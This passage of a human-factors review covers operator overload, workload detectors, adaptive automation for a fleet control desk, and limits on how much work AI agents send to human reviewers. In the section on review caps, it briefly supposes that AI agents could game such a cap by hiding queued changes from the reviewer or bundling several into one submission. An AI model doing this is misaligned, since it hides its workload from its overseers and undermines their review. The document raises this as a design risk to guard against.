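| Records of the work | Minutes to half an hour | None at the desk, though staff may object to the monitoring | A change in the requests looks like a change in the operator |

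People use the NASA Task Load Index to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, compared it with a newer questionnaire in an experiment on a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either detected the differences that interface researchers care about. Part of the problem is that workload is defined in many ways, with 68 definitions found in an earlier review. Still, scores on the index rose steadily with the number of vehicles in Colley and colleagues' simulator, so it can detect large differences between designs.

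A short workload rating taken during the work is more useful as a warning. *Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload to Explain Variance* (Howard, Innes and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies of command-and-control tasks in which performance tended to drop after people rated their workload above their own average. A centre that tries this should compare each operator's rating with that operator's usual rating instead of setting one limit for everybody.

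Howard and colleagues used a secondary task to avoid relying on self-report, assuming that people respond more slowly to a simple signal when the main task leaves them less attention. Their analysis covered 121 students, who tracked one or four of ten moving dots for 15 seconds at a time. Every three to five seconds a red square appeared, and the students pressed a key.

Slower key presses over the previous 60 to 90 seconds predicted worse tracking, even after the analysis controlled for the number of dots and the score on the previous trial. A slowdown of 100 milliseconds over that period was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of a correct answer, and the same slowdown during the trial itself with about 7 per cent lower odds. More than 95 per cent of the estimates for individual students were in the same direction.

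This is good evidence that workload helps predict performance in the next minute, but the effect is small. For a student who normally gets 90 per cent of answers right, a 5 per cent cut in the odds lowers that to about 89.5 per cent, which is too small a drop to justify calling in a colleague. The score on the previous trial also predicted the next one, so recent mistakes are worth watching even though they are a late warning sign.

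Having to respond to a flashing square would add work for operators at a busy fleet desk. The software could instead time something they already do, such as acknowledging routine status messages. An operator who normally takes two seconds and now takes six is either short of attention or has decided that the messages can wait, and both are useful to know.

### Sensors on new people and new days

Physiological detectors are trained on recordings of people doing easy and hard tasks, then used to classify new recordings. They are much more accurate when the new recording comes from the same session as the training data than when it comes from a different person, day or job.

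*Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones in people whose data it had not been trained on. Eleven participants did reasoning puzzles, arithmetic and a ball game, each at an easy and a hard level. Guessing would be right half the time. With EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, accuracy was 65 to 72 per cent depending on the task, compared with 56 to 60 per cent with the heart signal alone. Extra sensors did not reliably improve accuracy, and in the ball game, EEG alone scored better than EEG paired with any other signal.

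*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covers 83 people in 96 sessions of a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. Using body signals and eye tracking, the software classified load correctly about 75 per cent of the time for people who were not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eye tracking alone scored 0.83, and six body signals together scored only 0.62. Among the single body signals, the heart signal did best on the pooled data, the reverse of what Gkikas and colleagues found.

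The best signal also changed with the task. Pupil size scored 0.80 in the memory test but 0.64 in driving. Facial expressions scored 0.88 in driving but no better than guessing in either game. A detector trained only on the memory test did badly on driving, and its confidence estimates were far off. Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, likewise report that such classifiers do not transfer well between tasks. A fleet company would therefore need to record its own operators at their desks.

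Faster readings are less accurate. In one of Oppelt and colleagues' models, the score rose from 0.74 with five seconds of data to 0.82 with 90 seconds. At a desk where demand can double within a minute, waiting 90 seconds may use up much of the warning time.

There is less evidence about how well the software works on a new day. Oppelt and colleagues kept all of a person's sessions together when they divided the data, so their figure of 75 per cent does not show how well software trained on an operator last week would work on the same operator today. Roy, Hinss and colleagues set up a competition to get more researchers working on variation between sessions, which they call a major challenge in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (2022). The data came from 15 people who did a multitasking test in three sessions a week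 apart, according to *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework*. A buyer should ask a supplier for results from software tested on a different day from the one it was trained on.

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a review, reports a much higher figure of 95 per cent accuracy for drivers, from a test that split the recordings into ten parts and held back each part in turn. If parts of the same person's recording fall on both sides of such a split, the software can score higher by recognising the person. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* identifies this problem, and also describes the risk that software learns to detect an extra subtask instead of the load it creates. The first review also describes one person who wore a skin sensor for more than 90 hours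 of daily life, where the score was 0.63 on the same scale from guessing to perfect.

Some signals barely respond to load, and others respond in a way that is hard to interpret. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* (Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played Tetris at different speeds while switching off alarms. Heart and skin measures barely differed between the conditions. Brain activity, measured by the oxygen in the blood, rose with load up to a point and then fell, possibly because people were tired or had disengaged. A moderate reading could therefore come from an operator who is comfortable or from one who has stopped trying. By contrast, *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of a multitasking test, lists a study in which EEG changed under higher workload but tracking and monitoring scores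 stayed the same.

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, advise caution when using several measures at once because they may not agree well, especially for an individual operator. Sensor comfort is now less of an obstacle. In *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System*, a single sensor in the ear distinguished high from low workload with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy.

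A more basic problem is that the detectors of Gkikas and Oppelt learned to tell an easy task from a hard one. A hard task does not always mean overload, since people can still play a hard level of a game well. Oppelt and colleagues say that they estimate the demand a task imposes, but a control centre can already read much of that from its list of requests. It still lacks a way to tell whether a particular operator is close to the limit at that demand.

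### Signs in the work log

A fleet desk's own records are easy to collect. The argument for using them to detect overload rests mainly on Hockey's theory that performance on secondary tasks declines first. The invented log below shows what that decline might look like over two hours.

| Half-hour starting | Requests answered | Vehicles waiting at the end | Age of oldest request | Answers followed by a check | Typical length of note |
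|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 10 | 2 | 2 min | 9 of 10 | 18 words |
| 14:30 | 12 | 2 | 4 min | 10 of 12 | 14 words |
| 15:00 | 13 | 3 | 11 min | 6 of 13 | 7 words |
| 15:30 | 13 | 3 | 19 min | 2 of 13 | 4 words |

The first two measures look good this afternoon, as the operator is answering more requests than before and the queue is hardly growing. But one vehicle has been waiting for 19 minutes while the operator answered newer requests, which may have been easier. The operator has also nearly stopped checking whether vehicles got through, and some of those vehicles may soon be back in the queue.

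The age of the oldest request is the easiest sign to use. It needs no baseline for each operator, and it can reveal a neglected vehicle that would not be apparent from queue length. However, it is partly a measure of failure, since someone is already waiting too long. Skipped checks may appear earlier but take longer to confirm. An operator who normally checks nine answers in ten will, by chance, skip three or more in a set of ten about 7 per cent of the time, and five or more about once in 600 sets. At 20 requests an hour, each set takes half an hour.

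Changes of strategy are harder to judge. The log can show that an operator has stopped taking requests in order of arrival, has begun to answer several with the same route, or no longer opens the second camera view, but any of these could be a sensible response to a busy hour. Notes also get shorter when ten vehicles stop for the same reason, and an experienced operator may skip a check that has never found anything. Each operator therefore has to be compared with their own handling of the same type of request at other times. If managers start to judge staff by the length of their notes, operators will write longer notes, and note length will no longer help detect overload.

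### Whether slow recovery is a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for slower recovery from small disturbances, which some systems show as they approach a tipping point. The worked example of an operator whose speed depends on the backlog behaves this way. Suppose a couple of extra requests push the backlog slightly above its usual level. At 0.6 arrivals a minute, half of the excess is gone after 2.4 minutes. At 0.9 this takes 6 minutes, at 0.95 about 9, and at 0.99, just short of the point where no margin remains, about 22.

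That result is about an equation, and the evidence from people is thinner and concerns something slightly different. Howard and colleagues found that earlier workload still affected performance a minute or so later, and they cite driving studies in which people did not return to normal immediately after a demanding task. *The Effect of Prior Task Loading on Mental Workload* (Morgan and Hancock, 2011) describes another example of hysteresis in driving. The effects of workload therefore persist, but none of this evidence shows that they persist longer as a person gets closer to breaking down, which an early warning requires.

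Slow recovery in the log would not prove that a tipping point is near, because the ordinary queue also recovers more slowly as arrivals rise, and it has no tipping point. Slow recovery is a sign of little spare capacity, whatever the reason. It also gives no warning of a collapse caused by a single large disturbance. At 0.6 arrivals a minute, the operator in the worked example recovers quickly from every small disturbance until a power cut stops 12 vehicles and causes a collapse.

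A centre can still measure recovery easily by recording how long the backlog takes to return to normal each time it jumps by two or three items. To test whether recovery time predicts breakdown, researchers would have to give operators the same small disturbance at several levels of demand, then raise demand until performance broke down and check whether the operators whose recovery had slowed most broke down first.

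### Counting false alarms

Overload is rare on a well-run desk, so most alarms from even a good detector are false. An operator who is overloaded for 2 per cent of a twelve-hour shift is overloaded for about 14 of its 720 minutes. A detector that gives one reading a minute might trigger in 80 per cent of the overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and stay silent in 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). Both values are assumptions, and generous ones given the accuracy on new people.

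The detector catches 80 per cent of the shift's 14.4 overloaded minutes, or 11.5 minutes. It also triggers in 10 per cent of the other 705.6 minutes, which produces about 71 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven is correct. The detector is right in 90 per cent of minutes overall, but one that never triggered would be right in 98 per cent, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure for choosing a detector.

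| Sensitivity | Specificity | Overloaded minutes caught | Wrong triggers per shift | Share of triggers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10.8 | 176 | 6% |
| 80% | 90% | 11.5 | 71 | 14% |
| 80% | 99% | 11.5 | 7 | 62% |

Staff will learn to ignore a warning lamp that lights wrongly 71 times a shift. False alarms do more harm if each one also shifts work between person and machine. An EEG index triggered such shifts in the air traffic control study *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*.

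Waiting for three triggers in a row before raising an alarm probably prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in successive minutes were independent. With independent errors, three false triggers in a row would happen less than once a shift. But whatever misled the detector at 10:05, such as a brisk walk back from a break, is probably still present at 10:06. The rule also delays every genuine alarm by two minutes and misses short episodes.

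Using the log to decide when to consult the detector works better. Suppose all the overload falls within the two busiest hours of the shift, which the centre can recognise from the arrival rate. If the centre ignores the detector at other times, it still catches 11.5 overloaded minutes, but wrong triggers drop from 71 to about 11, and roughly half of all triggers are right. However, the centre will miss an operator who gets into difficulty with a single very hard request on a quiet night.

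## Making the machine demand less as load rises

When an operator nears the limit, a control centre can call in a colleague, but it can also have the software reduce its demands on the operator straight away. Hancock and Chignell proposed an interface that would do this automatically. They plotted workload by the time left for action, the distance from the goal and the effort needed, and drew contours joining the combinations that create equal workload. The interface would use this plot to move tasks between person and machine, to keep the operator's load stable and the whole system's performance on its main task acceptable.

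The machine can relieve the operator in a different way on each axis. A vehicle waiting in a lay-by gives the operator more time than one blocking a lane. An operator who only has to approve a route starts closer to the goal than one who begins with an empty map, and one clear camera picture takes less effort to read than six. Relieving the operator can conflict with serving passengers, though, because software could keep the operator's load low by leaving passengers stranded.

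### Six ways to ask for less

Load shedding means postponing, simplifying or dropping tasks to protect the important ones. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish four things software can change to help a busy person: who does a task, when they do it, how person and machine exchange information, and what information the machine presents. The table applies their scheme to the fleet desk, starting with the measure that takes least from the operator.

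| Measure | What changes | Example | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a message | When | A low-battery notice waits until the operator closes the current request | Early knowledge of minor matters |
| Group requests | When and what | Twelve vehicles stopped by one power cut appear as one item | A separate first look at each vehicle |
| Shorten requests | What and how | One picture and two possible routes replace six camera views and an empty map | Detail that might contradict the proposal |
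| Drop low-value requests | What | The software stops asking for confirmation of routine arrivals | The chance to spot a problem among them |
| Take over a task | Who | The software checks whether each vehicle got through | The decision, and some practice |
| Put the machine in a safe state | Whether anyone has to decide now | The vehicle parks legally and lets its passengers out | Any say in whether the trip continues |

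It makes sense to try the measures in this order because mistakes generally do more harm with the later ones. If the software wrongly delays a notice, the operator hears about a flat battery a few minutes late, but a vehicle may be in the wrong street before anyone looks if the software wrongly takes over a decision.

Delaying requests can by itself prevent a collapse. In the worked example, 12 extra requests at once overwhelm an operator who normally receives 0.6 a minute. If the software shows only six of them and holds the others for ten minutes, the backlog rises to 7.5, falls to about 3.8 before the other six appear, and then peaks at about 9.8, below the tipping point of 11.9. The operator recovers, but six vehicles wait ten minutes longer, so the software has to delay requests from vehicles that can wait safely. The calculation also assumes that requests put no pressure on the operator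 until they reach the screen, which may not be true if the operator knows the software is holding some back.

Grouping works best when the requests share a cause. If all 12 vehicles have stopped at dark traffic lights, the operator might need three minutes to find a way round the junction and 15 seconds per vehicle to confirm that it applies, for a total of six minutes instead of 12. However, the operator could overlook a vehicle in the group that stopped at the same junction for a different reason, such as a person lying in front of it. The operator must therefore be able to open each vehicle's picture with no more than one click.

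Related measures are already in use. Feigh and colleagues mention that modern airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing. They also describe the Communications Scheduler, a system for soldiers that sorts incoming messages when it detects a high workload. Soldiers then fetch the messages when they have time.

It is hard to choose the right moment to deliver a delayed message. Feigh and colleagues cite a model that used bodily signals and a description of people's tasks to predict whether they could be interrupted, but it agreed with their own reports only 78 per cent of the time. A fleet desk can more easily hold the message until the operator closes a request.

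It is harder for software to take over tasks at a fleet desk than in most experiments. If software could safely answer a vehicle's request at peak times, it should have been answering such requests all along. But it can take over the work around the request, such as marking closed streets, checking that vehicles got through, and sending the next vehicle along a route the operator has just approved. Hockey's theory predicts that an overloaded operator will neglect these secondary jobs first, so they are also the jobs where software is most likely to do work that would otherwise go undone.

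Putting a vehicle in a safe state reduces human workload only if the vehicle can stay there. A taxi parked legally with no passengers can wait two hours without adding to anyone's work, but a truck that has pulled off the freeway cannot.

### Deciding what triggers a change

Feigh and colleagues sort triggers into five classes, and a fleet desk could use all of them. The operator can press a button, or a sensor can estimate the operator's workload. The driving software can report a fault. A weather service can warn of hail. The backlog can pass a limit. A time or place can also be the trigger, such as the evening rush or the entrance to a tunnel.

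Triggers from outside the control room give the most warning. A hail warning can start grouping before the first vehicle stops, whereas a sensor on the operator responds only after the requests have affected the operator. Sensors also produce many false alarms when overload is rare. A limit on the backlog or on the age of the oldest request triggers later than a weather warning, but it doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind. Time alone is a weak trigger, according to Feigh and colleagues, presumably because one evening rush can be much busier than another.

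Designers also have to decide when the help should stop. Feigh and colleagues observe that earlier work focused more on switching aids on than on how long they should stay on or what should switch them off. They point to aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged when the crew did not expect it.

### What happened when software offered help by itself

Adaptive automation changes how work is divided by itself, in response to the operator or the situation. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to the 1960s and describe a US Navy programme that paid for much of the early testing. In one version, a physiological detector switches on an aid when it registers high workload. Hancock and colleagues report a significant improvement in performance in Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment on controlling uncrewed aircraft, but do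 not say how large it was. Wilson, a co-author of the article, warns that help at the wrong moment can interfere with operators and increase the demands on them.

The air traffic control study *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* used mild forms of help that left all decisions to the human. Twelve students near the end of a three-year course in Toulouse each handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios, with the first five minutes easy and the last five hard. In one scenario, the software switched on four aids whenever an EEG index, averaged over 30 seconds, passed that student's threshold. It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio, and drew a shrinking box around aircraft at risk of collision.

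The aids came on more often in the hard part, as intended, and the students operated the interface faster in the scenario with aids. Their EEG index rose from the easy part to the hard part only when the aids were unavailable. Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The positive results have p-values between 0.03 and 0.045, which is weak support with only 12 people and several tests. The EEG result is also weak because the same index was used both to switch the aids on and to evaluate them.

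Help that increased with workload had mixed results in a drone-swarm simulator. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people used a swarm to search for vehicles while software rated their workload on five levels. At level 4, the software flashed unread messages and zones without drones. At level 5 (overload), it also marked possible targets on the map, sent drones to empty zones and carried out inspections. Rauffet compared the results with those of an earlier experiment that used the same scenario without aids.

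With the aids, people processed more messages, detected a larger share of the vehicles and kept more closely to the prescribed procedures, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at level 4, but their time in overload did not change significantly. Rauffet explains that in this task, people who search more actively find more targets and so give themselves more to do. An aid can therefore improve results without making the operator less busy. The two experiments ran separately, so they may also have differed in ways other than the aids.

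In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) tested whether changing the way people interact with a machine could help as much as automation. SAHRTA is their software for adapting a supervisor's tasks to estimated workload. Eighteen people walked between four separate screens to keep a moving target centred, watch gauges, manage fuel tanks and answer radio messages. The full trial lasted 52.5 minutes and moved between low, normal and excessive workload.

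Ten people worked without adaptation. The other eight spent half the trial with both kinds of adaptation and the other half with only one. The automation took over tasks the person was not working on at that moment. The changed interaction let people answer the radio by speaking instead of walking to the screen, and used sounds or visual signals depending on which sense was less busy. The table shows average results under excessive workload.

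| Measure | No adaptation (10 people) | Automation (4) | Changed interaction (4) | Both (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, in pixels | 200 | 116 | 113 | 126 |
| Fuel tanks in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Gauge and light faults corrected in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Seconds to answer the radio | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Changing the interaction helped about as much as taking tasks away, which supports trying the milder measures first. People also rated their workload lower during periods of excessive load when they had some form of adaptation (15.2 compared with 18.7, on a scale from 6 to 30). But two of the groups had only four people each, and the combination did worse than no adaptation at keeping fuel in range. The spoken replies were also easier than they would be in practice, because the software could not recognise words and accepted anything a person said as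 correct.

None of the air traffic, drone and SAHRTA experiments included a group whose aids stayed on all the time or came on at random. They can show that certain aids help busy people, but they can't show that the benefit came from switching the aids on at the right moment. If an aid does no harm on a quiet shift, a control centre may do better to leave it on and avoid having to choose a trigger.

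### Help that comes too late

A backlog past the tipping point keeps growing until the software acts. Suppose 12 extra requests have pushed the operator's backlog in the worked example to 13.5, and an aid can answer half of all new requests. Cutting arrivals from 0.6 to 0.3 a minute raises the tipping point to about 17.2. The backlog takes about 19 minutes to reach that level, so halving arrivals reverses its growth only if the aid starts before then.

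When the desk is busier, the same aid has to start sooner. At 0.9 arrivals a minute, it has to begin within about nine and a half minutes of a burst of eight requests. If it starts later, it has to remove more work to achieve the same result, so the software may need to skip the mild measures and park vehicles at once.

The intervals for averaging and checking use up some of this time. Heard and colleagues point out that a system that checks whether to change its aids only every five minutes can leave a person overloaded for up to five minutes. They also warn that very frequent corrections make the system oscillate.

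### Switching on and off too often

Each switch takes some effort from the operator. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, measured this with 40 people who did several tasks at once for 20 minutes. One of the tasks changed between manual and automatic control after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. People's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before. The difference was not significant over windows of a minute or longer.

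Rowan found no measurable change in performance around the switches, and automatic control lowered the average workload rating from 51 to 37 per cent. Any harm from a single switch is therefore small compared with the benefit of five minutes of lower workload. The switches were five minutes apart, however, and switching every minute could do more harm than good.

That can easily happen when the aid switches on and off at the same limit. Suppose that during a busy spell the backlog grows by one request a minute without the aid and shrinks by one a minute with it. In the middle columns of the table, the aid runs whenever the backlog is 8 or more. In the two right-hand columns, it starts at 8 and runs until the backlog falls to 4.

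| Minute | Backlog, one limit | Aid | Backlog, two limits | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Off | 7 | Off |
| 1 | 8 | On | 8 | On |
| 2 | 7 | Off | 7 | On |
| 3 | 8 | On | 6 | On |
| 4 | 7 | Off | 5 | On |
| 5 | 8 | On | 4 | Off |
| 6 | 7 | Off | 5 | Off |
| 7 | 8 | On | 6 | Off |
| 8 | 7 | Off | 7 | Off |
| 9 | 8 | On | 8 | On |

The single limit causes nine switches in nine minutes, and the pair causes three. If each switch raises workload for 30 seconds, the operator spends four and a half minutes adjusting with the single limit and one and a half with the pair. A wider gap between the limits spaces the switches further apart. When the backlog changes by one request a minute, a gap of four requests keeps switches at least four minutes apart, and a gap of eight doubles that.

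SAHRTA also used separate limits, automating tasks when the software predicted a performance score below 0.70 for the next minute and returning them when the prediction rose above 0.85. It could also act on workload, but only after three estimates in a row agreed. A brief disturbance could still affect all three, which weakens this safeguard. The software made an estimate every five seconds from the previous 30 seconds of data, so three consecutive estimates shared 20 seconds of it.

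The rules can also conflict. A person who copes well by working very hard could produce three estimates of overload and a predicted score above 0.85. The overload rule would then switch automation on, while the performance rule would switch it off. Heard and colleagues do not say which takes priority. The overload rule should, because this person's compensatory effort hides the danger.

Two limits don't stop the switching completely, as the table shows. At minute 5 the backlog is down to 4 because the aid has been working, but requests are still arriving as fast as before. Once the aid stops, the backlog climbs again. So the software should also check demand before it withdraws help. It can count all arrivals, including those the aid handles, and keep the aid on until the operator could handle that number alone.

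### Confusion about who is doing what

An operator who loses track of what the software is doing may repeat its work or leave a job undone. Suppose that at 14:00 the software starts checking whether vehicles got through, and it stops at 14:20, when the backlog has fallen. If the operator misses the change, nobody checks vehicles after that, and the first sign of trouble may be a vehicle that has been stuck for half an hour.

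Feigh and colleagues list such surprises among the unsolved problems of adaptive systems. They also note that giving part of a job to software creates extra monitoring and coordination work, because the person often remains responsible for the result. The problem is worse when the software has the authority to restrict what that person can do about the result.

Clear signals seem to help. Hancock and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaber and co-workers with a remotely controlled rover, in which sounds and visual cues about the adaptive automation improved performance and reduced the loss of awareness that comes from being out of the loop. At a fleet desk, each task could show who currently has it. The software should finish any check it has started, and it should keep a task until the operator accepts its return, because an operator too busy to accept it probably shouldn't be getting it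 back yet.

### Losing practice

People lose skills they don't use. Feigh and colleagues suggest that adaptive systems may cause less skill loss than permanent automation, because these systems automate some tasks only when necessary and leave them to the person the rest of the time.

The argument works for ordinary skills but is less convincing for skills that people need only under pressure. If the software takes over whenever the backlog reaches eight, the operator gets plenty of practice with two or three requests but none with ten, and may have to manage ten alone when the software fails. Simulator sessions can provide that practice. Handing tasks back during quiet periods also keeps the easy skills fresh, though operators may resent work that seems pointless.

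### Who should decide when to change

With adaptable automation, the operator changes how much work the machine does. A fleet operator might press a button to have the software check vehicles for the next half hour. Adaptive automation would start the checks automatically.

The best argument for adaptive automation is that overloaded people are bad at asking for help. A request takes time and attention, which they lack. Feigh and colleagues cite Tulga and Sheridan's finding that people don't plan ahead when they are very busy. They also cite Moray and co-workers, who found that under time pressure, working out the best order for tasks uses up the time that a better order would save. People may also fail to see that they need help. On the night of the collision over Überlingen, the lone controller saw no need to call back his colleague.

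The experiments with automatic aids give this side some further support, since people often did better with the aids than without them. But nobody in the air traffic, drone or SAHRTA experiments could turn the aids on themselves, so those experiments don't show that the software chose better moments than people would have.

Miller and Parasuraman instead argue for delegation, in which a supervisor hands tasks to the automation much as they would to a junior colleague. The supervisor chooses the task, the method and how closely to check the result. This avoids two of the problems described above. The supervisor knows who is doing what, having arranged it, and a faulty estimate of workload cannot trigger an unwanted change. The second problem can be serious, since the software in the air traffic study distinguished easy from hard traffic with only 75 per cent accuracy in the calibration data.

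Studies have compared the two approaches directly, including one by Bailey and co-workers from 2006 that Feigh and colleagues cite. In 2013, Hancock and colleagues still listed the relative merits of changes by the system and changes by the user as an open question.

In intermediate arrangements, the software can ask permission before each change or act unless the operator objects. Asking permission keeps the operator in charge but adds work when the operator is busiest. If each question takes ten seconds, 30 questions an hour take five minutes, and the aid starts to resemble clumsy automation. Acting unless the operator objects adds almost no work, but a busy operator's silence may only mean that the message went unread.

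A fleet desk does better to settle most of this before the shift gets busy. At the start of the shift, the operator and the team leader can agree which tasks the software may take over and at what backlog. The software then makes those changes without further prompts, and the operator can cancel any of them with one action. People make the decisions while they have time to think, and the changes surprise them less. The agreement only covers situations that someone foresaw, so the button should remain.

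The case for acting automatically is strongest for the first and last measures on the list. Delaying a notice is harmless enough to need no permission, and a vehicle that can't get an answer in moving traffic has to make itself safe whether or not anyone agrees. Of all the measures, taking over tasks most needs agreement in advance.

### A plan for the vehicle fleet

A supervisory AI directs other machines, or divides work between them and a human supervisor. The plan below shows how it might manage requests for the operator in the worked example. The limits apply to an arrival rate of 0.8 a minute, at which the backlog usually settles near 2.4 and has a tipping point near 9.1.

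| Backlog | Starts at | Ends at | What the supervisory AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | – | Passes on every request in full, with the most urgent first. Holds minor notices until the operator closes a request. Leaves checks and street closures to the operator. |
| High | 5 | 3 | Groups requests that share a cause. Shows one picture and two routes, with the rest a click away. Drops routine confirmations. Takes over checks and street closures. Alerts a second operator if the backlog stays high for five minutes. |
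| Excessive | 7 | 4 | Keeps the measures for high backlog and calls in the second operator at once. Passes on only requests that involve danger or a blocked road. Reuses approved routes at the same obstruction. Parks other vehicles where they can stay, and sends no new trips into the affected area. |

The first limit is 5 because this operator works fastest with five requests open. The limit of 7 leaves room for about two more requests before the tipping point. At 0.9 arrivals a minute the tipping point drops to 7.7, so the supervisory AI should lower its limits as arrivals increase. Before it ends either set of measures, it should also check that total arrivals over a recent period, such as the past ten minutes, have stayed low enough for the operator to handle alone.

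High backlog will be common. In an ordinary queue with 0.8 arrivals a minute, chance alone produces five or more open requests about a third of the time. At 0.6 arrivals a minute, this happens about 8 per cent of the time. Operators therefore have to be able to tolerate the measures at this level every day, and a team that finds them annoying should raise the limit or cut the number of vehicles. Excessive backlog should be rare enough for someone to review every case afterwards.

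For example, if a power cut stops 12 vehicles at dark traffic lights while two requests are open, the backlog jumps from two to 14. The supervisory AI reclassifies the load directly from low to excessive. It finds that two of the vehicles are blocking the junction and parks the other ten, which can reach legal parking spaces. The operator now has five items instead of 14: the two earlier requests, the two blocking vehicles and one question about a route round the junction.

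The ten parked vehicles are still part of the team's backlog. The supervisory AI has to keep them on a list the operator can open, with the deadline for attending to each one, and release them gradually as requests clear. If it left them out of its count, the backlog would appear to be 5 and soon fall below 4. The measures would then end, and all ten vehicles could request help at once.

A larger backlog should not widen the supervisory AI's permissions. If the driving software needs human approval to cross a solid line when the backlog is 2, it still needs that approval when the backlog is 14. If the request goes unanswered, the correct response is to keep the vehicle safe and let it wait, even if passengers complain.

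These limits come from an invented example, so a control centre would need to find its own in a simulator. It should test three versions of the plan, with the measures always on, switched by the operator, and switched by the supervisory AI. If the always-on version does as well as the others, it is the best choice because it is the simplest. The centre should also test what happens if the supervisory AI fails while ten vehicles are parked. The vehicles need to be able to stay parked without the AI, because otherwise the operator would get the whole backlog back just as the AI stopped helping.

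## Limiting how much work AI agents send to their supervisors

A control centre that eases the load only after the backlog rises may act too late. It can also decide, before operation starts, how much work its machines may send to each person. Companies that use AI agents now face the same decision. These agents are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little guidance, and they often need a person to approve the result. A coding agent, for example, writes a change to a program and submits it for review.

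### Three limits to set in advance

A company can limit the number of machines per supervisor, the number of requests per hour, or the amount of unfinished work. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day to check changes from coding agents, and each change takes 15 minutes. The reviewer can check at most 16 a day, or 11 if they are kept busy for no more than 70 per cent of that time, the ceiling from the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. If each agent submits two changes a day, the reviewer can then supervise five agents.

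That number is right only while each agent submits two changes a day. If a software update doubles their speed, five agents submit 20 changes a day, and the backlog grows by four a day. A limit of 11 requests a day would prevent this, but would be too high on days when the changes are unusually difficult or the reviewer is unwell.

A cap on unfinished work adjusts to the reviewer's actual speed. Agents may start new tasks only while the number of changes awaiting review is below the cap, which follows from the longest wait the company will accept:

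Cap = completion rate × longest acceptable wait

If the reviewer finishes four reviews an hour and changes may wait at most two working hours, the cap is 8. The faster agents reach it after two days and can then submit changes only as fast as the reviewer finishes them. The cap must also be below the team's tipping point, if it has one. At 0.9 arrivals a minute, the fleet operator in the worked example has a tipping point of 7.7, so a cap of 12 would take effect too late.

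Agents can get round a badly designed cap on the number of changes awaiting review. If they keep writing changes and hold them until the list has room, the backlog still grows, but the reviewer can't see it. If they combine four changes into one submission, they stay within the cap, but the reviewer has four times as much to read. A company therefore needs to make agents stop working when the list is full, and to limit the size of each submission. Even then, with five agents and a cap of eight, four agents may be partway through tasks when the eighth change arrives, so the list could reach 12 unless the cap also counts tasks in progress.

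Someone also has to notice that an agent is waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague where to find some code. It asked the wrong colleague, then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A paused agent therefore needs confirmation that its request has reached the right list, and a deadline after which it asks again or stops safely.

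A vehicle in the middle of a junction can't safely wait for a place on the list, so for vehicles the cap has to take effect earlier, by keeping more of them off streets where they are likely to need help.

### Alarm limits in process plants

The process industries already have numerical targets for how often a control system alerts its operator. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) compares the targets in the international standard IEC 62682 with those in Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users. In normal operation, IEC 62682 allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes, and EEMUA recommends fewer. For the first ten minutes of an abnormal situation, the target is fewer than ten alarms.

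As with utilization, an average can hide a burst, so the peak needs its own target. If an operator gets 40 alarms in ten minutes and none in the rest of a twelve-hour shift, the average meets its target, but the peak is more than four times its limit.

IChemE's guidance on process safety metrics also defines an alarm flood, in which alarms come faster than the operator can effectively manage. Its example is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A company could use a similar pair of thresholds to decide when its agents must stop sending requests and when they may start again.

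The numbers won't suit every job. One alarm every ten minutes is six an hour, whereas the fleet operator who needs two minutes per request can finish 30. A plant operator may need the extra time to find the fault behind each alarm while keeping the rest of the plant running. Companies also have to be strict about what they count. If a company relabels half its requests as notifications, its request rate halves even though the operator has just as much to read.

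The best-known accident behind this guidance happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the investigation of the accident as the key incident report on alarm handling. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, an outlet line from the flare drum, a vessel in the system for burning off waste gas, ruptured and released a cloud of hydrocarbons. A heater ignited the cloud about 30 seconds later.

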